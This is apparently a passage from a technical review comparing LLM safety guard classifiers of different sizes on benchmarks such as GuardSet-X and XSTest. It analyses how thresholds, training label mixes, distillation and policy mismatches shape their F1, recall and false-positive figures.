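The 1B model's precision is between 48% and 50% everywhere, so it behaves like a guard that flags items at random a little less than half the time. On a balanced test, a random guard that flags a share q of items has an F1 of q/(0.5 + q). Flagging 47% of items at random would therefore give 0.485, the 1B model's average. A program that flags everything would get 0.667, and only six of the 19 guards average more.

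For one platform, Instagram, the appendix lists recall and false-positive rates for 23 risk categories, and these directly confirm the pattern. On average, the 1B model flags 43.9% of the unsafe items and 44.3% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. The 8B model flags 45.3% of the unsafe items and 6.6% of the safe ones, for a d′ of about 1.4. The two models catch nearly the same share of unsafe items, but the 1B wrongly flags almost seven times as many safe ones.

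On Instagram, the 1B model flags items a little under half the time, whatever they are about. Its recall stays between 38% and 52% across categories, and its false-positive rate stays between 39% and 51%. Even a weak guard would normally detect some kinds of harm more reliably than others. The 8B model's recall ranges from 12% to 72% across the same categories.

This uniformity suggests a fault in the test setup, because a model that received the text in the wrong place, or not at all, would produce the same pattern. In Young's test, the same model did separate harmful from harmless prompts, though only weakly. But Kang and colleagues say only that they used the default settings from each guard's tutorial, and they don't print the template, so this remains a suspicion. A 1B model might also fail on GuardSet-X's near-identical pairs because they are harder to classify than jailbreaks mixed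 with everyday conversations.

The appendix lists identical false-positive rates for two OpenAI moderation services in all 23 Instagram categories, so one row is probably a copying error. The 1B model's row looks correct, since it agrees with the precision calculated from F1 and recall.

The recovered precision is less reliable for the 8B model. The table gives averages over many risk categories, and the formula is exact only for a single set of items. On Instagram, applying the formula to the 8B's average F1 and recall gives a precision of 79%, while its average recall and false-positive rate imply 87%. For the 1B, whose results hardly vary between categories, the two methods agree to within half a point. The 8B's true precision is therefore probably higher than the recovered figures, by an amount that differs between areas.

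The 8B model has two separate problems. In human resources, education and code, its precision is better than chance but it catches only 7.5% to 19% of unsafe items, so it is too permissive for this benchmark. On the EU AI Act, GDPR, finance and law, its precision is around 50% or lower, which a different threshold wouldn't fix. In these four areas, the comparison is mostly between two guards that can't separate safe items from unsafe ones, so the one that flags more gets the higher F1 score.

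### Why F1 rewards flagging more

On a balanced test, F1 can be written without precision. If f is the false-positive rate,

F1 = 2R/(1 + R + f)

In the formula for F1, recall appears in the numerator, while the false-positive rate appears only in the denominator. At moderate recall, catching one more unsafe item raises F1 by more than wrongly flagging one more safe item lowers it. A permissive guard's low false-positive rate therefore comes with a much lower F1. Kang and colleagues found that most guards were permissive, with an average precision of 0.701 and recall of 0.479 in social media.

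On Instagram, the 8B model has a recall of 45.3% and a false-positive rate of 6.6%, which the equation converts to an F1 of about 0.60. Under the normal-curve model, lowering its threshold until it flagged 35% of safe items would raise recall to 84% and F1 to 0.77. Despite the higher F1, its d′ would be the same, and an operator might well find it worse.

Shifts of this size occur in practice. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the F1 of a set of small jailbreak-detection networks rose from 0.77 to 0.92 when the developers moved the threshold. That gain of 0.15 is larger than almost any gap between neighbouring sizes in a series. But the test had just 50 items, and if the developers also used those items to choose the threshold, 0.92 is too high an estimate.

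### Granite Guardian: the 3B model flags more

Unlike Llama Guard 3 1B, both Granite Guardian models clearly work on GuardSet-X, so comparing them is more informative. Each cell in the next table gives the 3B model's figure and then the 5B's. False-positive rates and d′ are calculated from the published F1 and recall.

| Area | F1 (%) | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
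| Social media, messaging | 71.1 / 69.5 | 81.6 / 65.5 | 48 / 23 | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| Social media, community | 70.5 / 70.3 | 86.7 / 71.8 | 59 / 32 | 0.9 / 1.0 |
| Social media, streaming | 71.9 / 67.4 | 82.5 / 61.4 | 47 / 21 | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| EU AI Act | 67.9 / 63.3 | 79.3 / 70.6 | 54 / 52 | 0.7 / 0.5 |
| GDPR | 78.2 / 80.3 | 87.8 / 80.0 | 37 / 19 | 1.5 / 1.7 |
| Human resources, service firms | 80.1 / 84.6 | 89.1 / 80.4 | 33 / 10 | 1.7 / 2.2 |
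| Human resources, customer-facing firms | 78.7 / 81.6 | 87.3 / 77.6 | 35 / 13 | 1.5 / 1.9 |
| Finance | 90.4 / 85.0 | 86.0 / 74.3 | 4 / 1 | 2.8 / 3.2 |
| Law | 80.2 / 66.8 | 74.3 / 50.7 | 11 / 1 | 1.9 / 2.3 |
| Education | 80.0 / 75.8 | 84.4 / 67.8 | 27 / 11 | 1.6 / 1.7 |
| Code | 63.8 / 64.0 | 54.6 / 50.9 | 17 / 8 | 1.1 / 1.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 85.0 / 87.7 | 90.0 / 89.5 | 22 / 15 | 2.1 / 2.3 |

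The 3B model has higher recall and a higher false-positive rate than the 5B in all 12 areas. It has the higher F1 in seven, but the 5B has the higher d′ in every area except the EU AI Act, where both models do badly.

Kang and colleagues single out finance and law as the smaller model's clearest successes. In law, the 3B leads by 13 points of F1. It catches 74% of the unsafe items and flags 11% of the safe ones, while the 5B catches half of the unsafe items and flags only about 1% of the safe ones. If the 5B also flagged 11% of the safe items, it would catch about 86% of the unsafe ones under the normal-curve model. Its F1 would then be about 0.87, higher than the 3B's.

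Some of the differences in d′ are too small to mean much, since the inputs are averages, but the direction is consistent. The published reversal seems to occur because the 3B model is stricter.

### ShieldGemma's strictness depends on the test

A guard's strictness can vary from one test to another, as it does with the ShieldGemma models. In Young's test, the 2B model flags more than the 9B, catching 44.9% of harmful prompts against 32.2%. In GuardSet-X's Instagram results, the 9B flags more, catching 27.9% against the 2B's 2.7%, with false-positive rates of 4.5% and 0.4% respectively.

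The threshold again makes the gap look larger than the difference in ability, though here the larger model does better. The 9B model catches ten times as many unsafe items as the 2B, but their estimated d′ values are closer, at about 1.1 for the 9B and 0.7 for the 2B.

The weights are the same in both tests, but the material, the policy, the template or some combination of these differs, and any of them can change how readily a guard outputs "Yes". A finding that one guard is stricter than another may therefore not hold in a different setup.

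### Qwen3Guard: the middle label acts as a second threshold

Qwen3Guard allows a cleaner comparison because its strict and loose modes apply different cut-offs to the same output. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports these F1 scores for the 0.6B, 4B and 8B models, in that order.

| Benchmark | Loose mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| SEval2.0, prompts | 48.2 / 38.9 / 38.0 | 72.8 / 80.8 / 79.9 |
| SEval2.0, replies | 43.0 / 39.9 / 38.1 | 59.7 / 66.5 / 66.3 |
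| SEval, prompts | 74.6 / 73.2 / 72.7 | 85.1 / 87.0 / 86.6 |
| SEval-Attack, prompts | 70.2 / 70.0 / 68.5 | 81.3 / 84.5 / 85.9 |
| Sorry-Bench, prompts | 91.2 / 90.4 / 88.4 | 93.6 / 95.1 / 94.3 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 76.5 / 81.9 / 81.3 | 58.9 / 63.4 / 63.7 |

In the first five rows, loose-mode F1 falls as model size increases, and the 0.6B model scores lowest in strict mode. On the SEval2.0 prompts, switching to strict mode adds 24.6 points for the 0.6B model and 41.9 for each of the two larger models.

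The table gives no recall, false-positive rate or base rate for SEval2.0, so d′ can't be calculated. But the two F1 scores still limit what can have happened. Let f now stand for the number of false alarms per unsafe item. Then the equation for F1 holds for any mix of items and can be solved for recall:

R = F(1 + f)/(2 − F)

Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, plus the controversial items, so its f is at least as high. For the 8B model on SEval2.0 prompts, F is 0.380 in loose mode and 0.799 in strict mode, so recall is 0.235(1 + f) in loose mode and 0.665(1 + f) in strict mode, each with its own f. Loose-mode recall is therefore at most 35% of strict-mode recall.

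The 8B and 4B models each labelled as "controversial" at least 64% of the harmful prompts they flagged at all. For the 0.6B model, the minimum is 44%. These minimums are calculated from the published F1 scores and don't rely on normal curves.

Since recall can't exceed 100%, the same equations put the 8B model's loose-mode recall between 23% and 35%, and the 0.6B model's between 32% and 55%. The 8B model's low score in loose mode therefore comes from missed prompts, most of which it had marked as doubtful. The 4B and 8B models score within a point of each other in both modes, so the mode doesn't explain the small gap between them.

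On ToxicChat, strict mode lowers every model's score by about 18 points, presumably because many of the prompts the models classify as controversial are labelled safe in that dataset. The 0.6B model scores below both larger models in either mode.

The choice of mode can also make a competing guard look much better. *CHILLGuard* (2026) compares a new 1.7B Chinese-language guard with Qwen3Guard on a new Chinese benchmark. In one group of harm categories, the new guard scores 82.2, while Qwen3Guard 0.6B averages 49.1 in loose mode and 76.4 in strict mode. The new guard leads by 33 points against loose mode and 6 against strict mode. In a second group, the leads are 44 and 10 points.

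*CHILLGuard* reports both rows, but *PGuard* tests Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, after setting its own guard's thresholds on a separate validation set. Using a validation set is a legitimate way to choose a threshold, but it means the new guard has a tuned threshold while the older one has a fixed setting. On a benchmark where strict mode works poorly for Qwen3Guard, such as ToxicChat, part of any gap would come from that difference.

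### What d′ assumes

A guard's recall and false-positive rate describe its performance at one threshold, called its operating point. Using d′ to predict its performance at other thresholds assumes that safe and unsafe scores follow normal curves of equal width, perhaps after stretching the score scale. If the unsafe scores are more spread out than the safe ones, d′ changes with the threshold, so we can't confidently use it to rank two guards whose operating points are far apart.

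For the Llama Guard pair in Young's test, the prediction that the 8B model could catch 78% of harmful prompts at the 1B's false-positive rate depends on equal widths. Without that assumption, the 8B is only guaranteed to catch about 48% at that rate, fewer than the 57.6% that the 1B catches. An operator could achieve this by blocking everything the 8B flags and a random 34% of the remaining prompts.

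So the 8B model's advantage at that point is likely but unproven. It would disappear if the model's scores for harmful prompts were spread about 1.6 times as widely as its scores for harmless ones. That could happen in a test that mixes obviously harmful requests with well-disguised ones.

The same trick shows that the 8B model outperforms the 1B in GuardSet-X's Instagram comparison, without any assumption about curves. Adding a random 40% of the unflagged items to the 8B's flags would raise its false-positive rate to 44%, the same as the 1B's, and its recall to 67%, compared with 44% for the 1B. The 1B is at chance level because its recall equals its false-positive rate, so any guard that is better than chance can achieve higher recall at the same false-positive rate, wherever their thresholds are.

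When a guard flags nothing, its results at a single threshold can't show whether the threshold is the problem. ShieldGemma 2B has an F1 and recall of zero on the EU AI Act, GDPR, finance and law in GuardSet-X. It might score every unsafe item slightly higher than every safe one but still below the threshold, or its scores might be random. Only the underlying probabilities could show which.

Some guards also lack the adjustable threshold that these calculations assume. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined guards for images and text, including one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For that guard, 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one. The reasoning had already determined the verdict before the guard gave it, so there were almost no intermediate scores to use as a cut-off. When its false-positive rate was limited to 1%, the guard kept only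 about a tenth of its recall. A d′ calculated from its normal operating point would have predicted a much smaller drop. A version that output only a label had smoother scores, so an operator could adjust its threshold.

Where scores are available, testers can avoid most of these problems by setting every guard to the same false-positive rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from one collection of chats. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from a second collection. Guards that are equally strict on one kind of traffic may differ on another, so a fair comparison needs the same harmless items for every guard, preferably ones that resemble the traffic the operator expects.

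Comparing one guard under two conditions can also help separate strictness from ability. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how guards that check AI agents' actions changed when the user's request was in another language. Among guards of 12B parameters or more, every statistically significant change was a rise in false positives. Every significant loss of recall came from a guard below 10B, although some small guards also over-blocked. The paper interprets this to mean that the larger guards became stricter overall, while the small ones became less able to tell unsafe actions from safe ones.

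If the only change in a guard is a lower threshold for flagging, it should flag more unsafe actions as well as more safe ones. If its false-positive rate rises while its recall stays the same, d′ falls, and the guard has lost some ability to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Unchanged recall doesn't show such a loss if the guard was already catching nearly all unsafe actions, because its recall had little room to rise.

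## How much does training decide the score?

Training can change a guard's score more than size does. Nvidia trained two guards from the same 7B model on the same examples. They differ only in how they treat one label, yet their average F1 scores on GuardSet-X are 17 points apart. In the two published cases where a larger version of a guard scored below a smaller one on that benchmark, the gap was 6.2 points for Llama Guard 3 and 2.5 points for Granite Guardian.

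A developer can make a guard of any size strict or permissive by choosing the mix of training examples and deciding how to label the doubtful ones. Guards from one family often differ in these choices as well as in size, so many size comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

### The share of safe examples

Preliminary experiments in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compared a training set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe samples to one with twice the proportion of safe samples. The extra safe samples made the model more permissive, so it labeled some borderline test items safe instead of unsafe.

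Probability theory predicts this. A classifier that learned its training data perfectly would give each text these odds of being unsafe:

odds = (P(text | unsafe) / P(text | safe)) × (unsafe examples / safe examples)

The first factor depends on the text, and the second only on the training mix. Doubling the number of safe examples halves the second factor, which halves the odds for every text. Suppose the balanced model gives a borderline prompt a score of 0.60, which is odds of 1.5. With twice as many safe examples, the odds fall to 0.75 and the score to 0.43, so the prompt now passes at a threshold of 0.5. A clearly harmful prompt that scored 0.95 falls only to 0.90 and is still flagged. Only texts that originally scored between 0.50 and 0.67 go from flagged to passing.

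In this ideal case the texts keep their order, so the new training mix has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.67, and d′ does not change. Real networks only approximate this, but the Qwen team saw the borderline flips that the formula predicts.

### How the Qwen team built the "controversial" label

The Qwen team used this effect to find the items for Qwen3Guard's middle label. Human annotators and synthetic data had supplied few controversial examples, so the team looked for items whose verdict depended on the training mix:

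1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on A, one with extra safe samples and one with extra unsafe samples, so that one is loose and the other strict. Tune the two ratios on a validation set.
3. Let both models label every item in B. If they disagree about an item, label it "controversial".
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

Splitting the data means that no model labels an item it has trained on, which it might simply have memorized.

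The team's description of step 2 appears to contain a mistake. The team calls the model with extra safe samples "PartA-Strict" and writes that it tends to predict "unsafe". This contradicts the finding the method is based on, that extra safe samples make a model more permissive. The most likely explanation is that the team swapped the two descriptions. The swap wouldn't change the final labels, because step 3 depends only on whether the models disagree.

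An ablation (a test that removes one part of a method) compares two 4B models, one trained with the new middle label and one without it. On ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis, the model without the label scores between the strict and loose modes of the model with it. This would be expected if ordinary two-label training puts the threshold somewhere between those modes.

The team then cleaned the labels, again training on one half of the data to correct the other, with the much larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher. This raised the 4B guard's average F1 on English prompts by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode. The strict-mode gain came entirely from ToxicChat, which rose by 3.3 points, while the changes on the other six tests cancelled out (calculated from the published table). Going from 4B to 8B parameters raised the same kind of average by 0.3 to 0.7 points, so cleaning the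 labels helped about as much as doubling the model's size.

### The Aegis pair: same model, one label changed

Nvidia's two Aegis guards give the cleanest comparison at a fixed size. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) collected about 26,500 prompts and conversations for *AEGIS*, and a team of 12 annotators labeled them. The annotators could mark an ambiguous item "Needs Caution" instead of unsafe.

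The researchers then fine-tuned Meta's original Llama Guard 7B twice on 11,000 samples, with the same settings both times. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They counted "Needs Caution" as unsafe for Aegis Defensive and as safe for Aegis Permissive. The label makes up about 13% of all annotations. If the 11,000 samples had the same mix, counting it as unsafe raised the unsafe share of the training data from about 48% to 61%.

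Each cell below gives AUPRC and then F1. The first column is Llama Guard before Nvidia's training.

| Test | Llama Guard 7B | Aegis Permissive | Aegis Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.845 / 0.76 | 0.847 / 0.77 | 0.844 / 0.68 |
| ToxicChat | 0.664 / 0.58 | 0.703 / 0.68 | 0.699 / 0.64 |
| Nvidia's own test | 0.930 / 0.62 | 0.941 / 0.76 | 0.941 / 0.85 |

The two Aegis guards rank items almost equally well, and their AUPRCs never differ by more than 0.004. Yet Permissive's F1 is nine points higher on OpenAI Moderation, and Defensive's is nine points higher on Nvidia's own test.

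Defensive probably leads on Nvidia's test partly because of how the test counts ambiguous items. The test has 639 unsafe, 412 safe and 148 ambiguous items, and according to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), the evaluation always treats ambiguous items as unsafe. A model that followed Permissive's training labels perfectly would label all 148 safe, so its F1 could not exceed 0.90, a limit that Defensive's labels don't impose.

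On Nvidia's own test, Defensive scores 23 points higher than the original Llama Guard in F1 but only about one point higher in AUPRC. Llama Guard already ranked these items well but rarely flagged them. Nvidia also replaced the policy in the template, so the change may not be due entirely to training.

Ghosh and colleagues also tuned a 43B model with the defensive labels. It scores 0.71 on OpenAI Moderation, 0.66 on ToxicChat and 0.89 on Nvidia's own test, beating the 7B Defensive guard by two to four points on each. But the 7B Permissive guard beats the 43B model on both outside tests, by six and two points respectively. A table listing only those two guards would make the smaller model look better and hide the larger model's advantage over the 7B guard trained on the same labels. Even the two guards with the same labels aren't perfectly matched, because the 43B model had more training epochs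 and a shorter prompt.

On GuardSet-X, the stricter guard, Defensive, scores higher than Permissive in all 12 areas. Its average F1 is 70.7, compared with 53.6 for Permissive (calculated from the published table). For social-media messages, *Poly-Guard* reports an F1 of 73.3 and recall of 70.6% for Defensive, and an F1 of 59.0 and recall of 48.6% for Permissive.

Across 23 risk categories on Instagram, Defensive catches 73% of the unsafe items and wrongly flags about 20% of the safe ones. Permissive catches 50% and wrongly flags about 7%. Both have an average d′ of about 1.6 (false-positive rates and d′ are calculated from the F1 and recall in each category). Defensive's 14-point lead in F1 therefore comes from flagging more items, with no sign that it better distinguishes unsafe items from safe ones. An operator who worries about wrongly blocking customers might reasonably prefer Permissive,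 despite its lower F1.

### Training against false alarms

Over-caution often comes from shortcuts learned in training. If most training examples that contain the word "bomb" are unsafe, a guard can do well in training by reacting to that word alone. The Qwen team generated pairs of prompts with the same structure, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat a harmless verb like "make" as a warning sign.

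Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the shortcut in *Safety Reconstructed* by revealing a prompt to several guards one token at a time and recording the probability of "unsafe". In a request for a person's credit card details, the words "credit card details" largely determined the verdict. Moving those words elsewhere in the prompt could reverse it, and the guards were often extremely confident after seeing only part of the text.

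Lek and colleagues trained their own 8B guard, LLaDA-Guard, with a different objective. The usual guard learns to predict one word, the verdict. LLaDA-Guard learns to fill in hidden words of the prompt, once assuming the prompt is safe and once assuming it is unsafe, and chooses the label that makes the actual words more probable. Every word therefore affects the training. They report fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that contain suspicious phrases, and better calibrated probabilities than Qwen3Guard's. They trained on 40,000 examples, compared with 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard.

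Most guards now do well on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports an F1 of 95.6 for a guard called Arbiter, which wrongly flags 4.8% of the harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a successor to Arbiter wrongly flags an even smaller share of harmless prompts.

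Good results on XSTest don't guarantee good results on other tests of over-caution. These are F1 scores on prompts from *YuFeng-XGuard*, where the last column is a separate benchmark of needless refusals:

| Guard | XSTest | Over-refusal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 94.8 | 9.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 94.4 | 41.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92.2 | 10.3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 91.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 90.8 | 10.0 |
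| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.4 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict mode | 85.7 | 8.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 82.8 | 15.4 |

WildGuard has the highest score on XSTest and one of the lowest on the other benchmark. All the scores in the last column are low, which suggests that unsafe prompts are rare in that set and that false alarms determine the scores. If both guards caught every unsafe prompt, WildGuard would wrongly flag about 20 harmless prompts for each unsafe one, and YuFeng-XGuard 8B would flag about three.

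Model size makes little difference in that column. The two YuFeng-XGuard models are 0.1 points apart and the two Qwen3Guard models are 1.8 points apart, while the two families are more than 30 points apart.

YuFeng-XGuard's developers trained it to avoid over-blocking. They took evasive replies from their data, had language models rewrite them as helpful and harmless answers, and trained the guard on the results so that it would let constructive replies through. Both sizes lead on SEval2.0, the team's main test of this ability. But the 8B model beats the best competing guard by about ten points on prompts and five on replies, even though the rewritten data consisted of replies. Something else in the recipe must be helping on prompts.

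Llama Guard 3 8B also does well on the over-refusal benchmark, probably because it flags few prompts of any kind. It was very permissive in both Young's test and much of GuardSet-X. YuFeng-XGuard 8B also has a low rate of false alarms, but it scores 94.3 on the SEval-Attack jailbreak prompts, where Llama Guard 3 8B scores 61.7.

ShieldGemma's strictness varies between tests even though its training doesn't. In Wu and colleagues' test, the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flag safe items at a much higher rate than they miss unsafe ones, whether the items are prompts, reasoning or replies. On GuardSet-X, ShieldGemma 2B does the opposite and catches under 6% of the unsafe items in ten of the 12 areas.

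### Siblings with different training

The fairest way to compare sizes is to train every model in a series on the same data in the same way. Google did this with ShieldGemma, and the Qwen team describes a single training process for all three Qwen3Guard models. Other developers treat the small model as a separate product.

The 8B and 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard models differ in training as well as size. The 8B model learned from 2.8 million labelled examples with written explanations. It was also trained on policies that change from one request to the next, and with reinforcement learning. The 0.6B model skipped these last two stages and was distilled from the 8B model.

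The small model's training combined two penalties. Forward KL divergence penalizes the small model for giving a low probability to outputs that the large model rates as likely. Used alone, it can spread the small model's probabilities too widely. Reverse KL divergence penalizes the small model for giving a high probability to outputs that the large model rates as unlikely, which can concentrate its probabilities on too few outputs. The developers used both so that each would limit the other's side effect.

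A student model that copies its teacher's probabilities tends to copy its strictness too. That may be why the two models score almost the same on the over-refusal benchmark. The 0.3-point gap between their prompt averages is also hard to interpret, because the small model's score partly reflects what the large one learned. The main thing the small model lacks is training to follow new rules from the operator, which the average doesn't measure.

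Meta's smallest guard went through more steps. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, describe how they compressed a guard to run on a phone. The compressed guard starts from Llama 3.2 1B, as the ordinary Llama Guard 3 1B does, and then the team:

1. removed the 4 of its 16 layers that changed their input least, and narrowed the remaining ones;
2. stored the weights as 4-bit numbers, retraining the model so that it could tolerate the rounding;
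3. cut the output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to the 20 that a guard needs;
4. distilled a larger guard into it. The detailed account names Llama Guard 3 8B as the teacher, although the introduction names Llama Guard 2 8B.

The result is 440 MB, about a seventh the size of the ordinary 1B guard. The table gives F1 and false-positive rate on Meta's internal test, both in percent. The nine-language averages are calculated from the published table.

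| Guard | English | Average of nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 / 4.0 | 89.4 / 4.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 89.9 / 9.0 | 85.9 / 8.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, compressed | 90.4 / 8.4 | 85.1 / 10.6 |

The compressed guard beats the ordinary 1B guard by half a point in English. Distillation from a larger teacher added 1.3 points to its F1 on internal test data, so it would probably have lost without that teacher. It loses on average across nine languages. Fedorov and colleagues write that it matches or beats the ordinary 1B guard in five of the eight languages other than English, but their table shows a higher F1 in three and a tie in one. Its false-positive rate isn't lower in any of the eight.

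In the same table, the 1B guard outscores the 8B in Italian, 89.7 to 87.3, but it wrongly flags 11.1% of safe items, compared with 3.8% for the 8B. Even on the developer's own test, the 1B guard's false-positive rate across the nine languages is about twice the 8B's, and the difference was much larger in Young's test.

Granite Guardian 3.0 shows a similar difference. On combined harm tests, Padhi and colleagues report slightly higher recall for the 2B model than for the 8B (74.7% against 73.5%) but much lower precision (61.4% against 78.1%). The 2B model therefore raises about 2.3 times as many false alarms (calculated from the published rates). The 2B model is stricter, but its threshold can't fully explain the difference, because its AUC is also lower (0.782 against 0.871), which means it is worse at separating harmful items from harmless ones.

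Distillation also passes on the teacher's rules. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) trains small guards with Llama Guard 3 as the teacher and also uses it as a baseline. It doesn't directly compare them with ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian or WildGuard because those models' harm categories are too different. This is sensible because a student that learned one guard's categories would have an advantage over guards that learned others.

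### GLiGuard and shared data

A test is easier for a guard when its items come from the same source as the guard's training data. Even if no item appears in both, the two sets share a writing style and a standard for what counts as unsafe.

*GLiGuard*, from Fastino Labs, reports what looks like the most striking win for a small guard. The model is a 0.3B-parameter encoder, which reads a text together with descriptions of the possible labels and scores every label in one pass, without generating text. On short inputs it takes 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Its average F1 on five prompt tests is 87.7, compared with 69.6 for ShieldGemma 27B.

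The developers trained GLiGuard on WildGuardTrain, and one of the five tests, WildGuardTest, is the companion to that dataset. Two others, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Tests included | GLiGuard 0.3B | ShieldGemma 27B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 87.7 | 69.6 | 18.1 |
| Without WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 73.5 | 14.3 |
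| OpenAI Moderation and Aegis 2.0 only | 77.1 | 76.1 | about 1 |

Dropping WildGuardTest narrows the gap by about four points and leaves GLiGuard's average unchanged. Most of the remaining gap comes from the two tests without harmless prompts. ShieldGemma 27B's F1 of 57.3 on HarmBench means it catches only 40% of the prompts, while GLiGuard catches 98%. On the other two tests, each guard wins one by more than ten points. ShieldGemma's score on OpenAI Moderation is probably an optimal F1, which helps it somewhat.

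GLiGuard's design also makes it more likely to flag content. The model predicts harm categories as well as a safe-or-unsafe verdict, and any predicted harm changes a "safe" verdict to "unsafe". This rule raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, but lowered it by 4.0 on OpenAI Moderation. The developers chose it because it gave the best average on these five tests. They might have left it out if the tests had included more harmless prompts.

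WildGuard 7B is a more useful comparison for GLiGuard than ShieldGemma is, because WildGuard's developers released its training data and the two guards therefore share much of it. GLiGuard is more than 20 times smaller than WildGuard, but its average prompt score is 87.7, compared with 88.0 for WildGuard.

On replies, GLiGuard appears to be slightly ahead, at 82.7 to 82.4, but that lead depends on one doubtful comparison. GLiGuard scores 84.5 on SafeRLHF, where no other guard in its table exceeds 70.5. GLiGuard's developers probably copied the other guards' scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, since the numbers match. Different papers also seem to use different selections from SafeRLHF, as Qwen3Guard 8B scores 70.5 in strict mode in its own report and 90.9 in *YuFeng-XGuard*. Without SafeRLHF, WildGuard leads GLiGuard by 88.5 to 82.1.

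WildGuard and GLiGuard differ most on replies to XSTest prompts, where WildGuard scores 94.7 and GLiGuard 74.3. GLiGuard's developers found that the harm-category rule sometimes reacts to surface cues in these replies, and they list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem still to fix. But switching the rule off raises the score only to 75.0. Training on WildGuard's data gave GLiGuard, a small encoder, nearly the same average score on prompts as the 7B WildGuard, but GLiGuard is still worse at recognizing harmless replies about alarming subjects.

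## What if the guard and the benchmark follow different rules?

A guard can apply its own safety policy correctly and still lose points because the benchmark's labels follow a different policy. Suppose a user swears at a chatbot. One policy treats abusive language as unsafe, while another covers only requests for help with something harmful. Guards built on these two policies will label the message differently, and the one whose policy matches the benchmark's will be marked correct. A larger guard can therefore score lower than a smaller one even if it makes fewer mistakes by its own rules.

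Developers seldom run into the problem in their own tests. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that they usually train and test a guard under a single policy. Meta's first Llama Guard had six harm categories, while Llama Guard 3 follows a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. The mismatch matters most when someone else runs guards from many developers on one test.

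### Fourteen guards on 79,331 items

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guards with 0.11B to 20B parameters on 79,331 English items and ranked them by recall, the share of unsafe items each guard caught. Qwen3Guard 4B came first with 84.0%. Llama Guard 4 12B caught 33.3%, and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, the largest model in the test, caught 24.9%. Harsh and colleagues conclude that larger is not safer and describe an "inverse correlation" between size and performance.

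They report a weakly positive correlation, not an inverse one, between the logarithm of model size and recall (r = 0.21, p = 0.48). If size and recall were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about half the time.

The figure also depends on which models count as guards. Three of the 14 are small classifiers for toxicity, politeness and hate speech. Without them, r is −0.23. Without Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard as well, it is +0.45 (both values calculated from the published table). With so few models, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero, and no two guards are different sizes of the same model. The test therefore shows little about the effect of size, but two of the largest guards did so badly that their scores need explaining.

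### What the two largest guards missed

The table shows recall by category, in percent. EthicalEye is the toxicity classifier.

| Category | Llama Guard 4 12B | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | EthicalEye 0.27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 81.5 | 61.3 | 97.7 | 41.6 |
| Violence | 80.7 | 36.5 | 98.0 | 18.6 |
| Health misinformation | 57.4 | 22.0 | 82.2 | 21.5 |
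| Hate speech | 32.8 | 34.1 | 89.2 | 48.3 |
| Sexual content | 29.7 | 26.8 | 89.1 | 77.5 |
| Threats | 20.5 | 11.4 | 72.6 | 44.2 |
| Harassment | 18.6 | 22.9 | 77.8 | 89.5 |
| Profanity | 12.1 | 8.6 | 76.3 | 92.3 |

Llama Guard 4 flags 80.7% of the violent items but only 12.1% of the profane ones. It also flags 11.0% of the safe items (calculated from its recall and precision), so it hardly distinguishes profanity from safe text.

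Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4 lists 14 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and abuse of code interpreters. The list doesn't include profanity or general harassment, so a guard that follows it should allow most swearing. But the safety policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes insults, offensive language, harassment and threats under "unethical acts".

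Harsh and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that Llama Guard 4 relies on matching keywords. Their evidence is that it does much better on explicit harms than on implicit ones. But it does worst on profanity, which should be the easiest category for a keyword matcher.

Llama Guard 4 also scores low on hate and sexual content, which are both on Meta's list. It catches only about a third of the items in each category. Either it is weak at detecting them, or the benchmark's categories include milder material than Meta's do.

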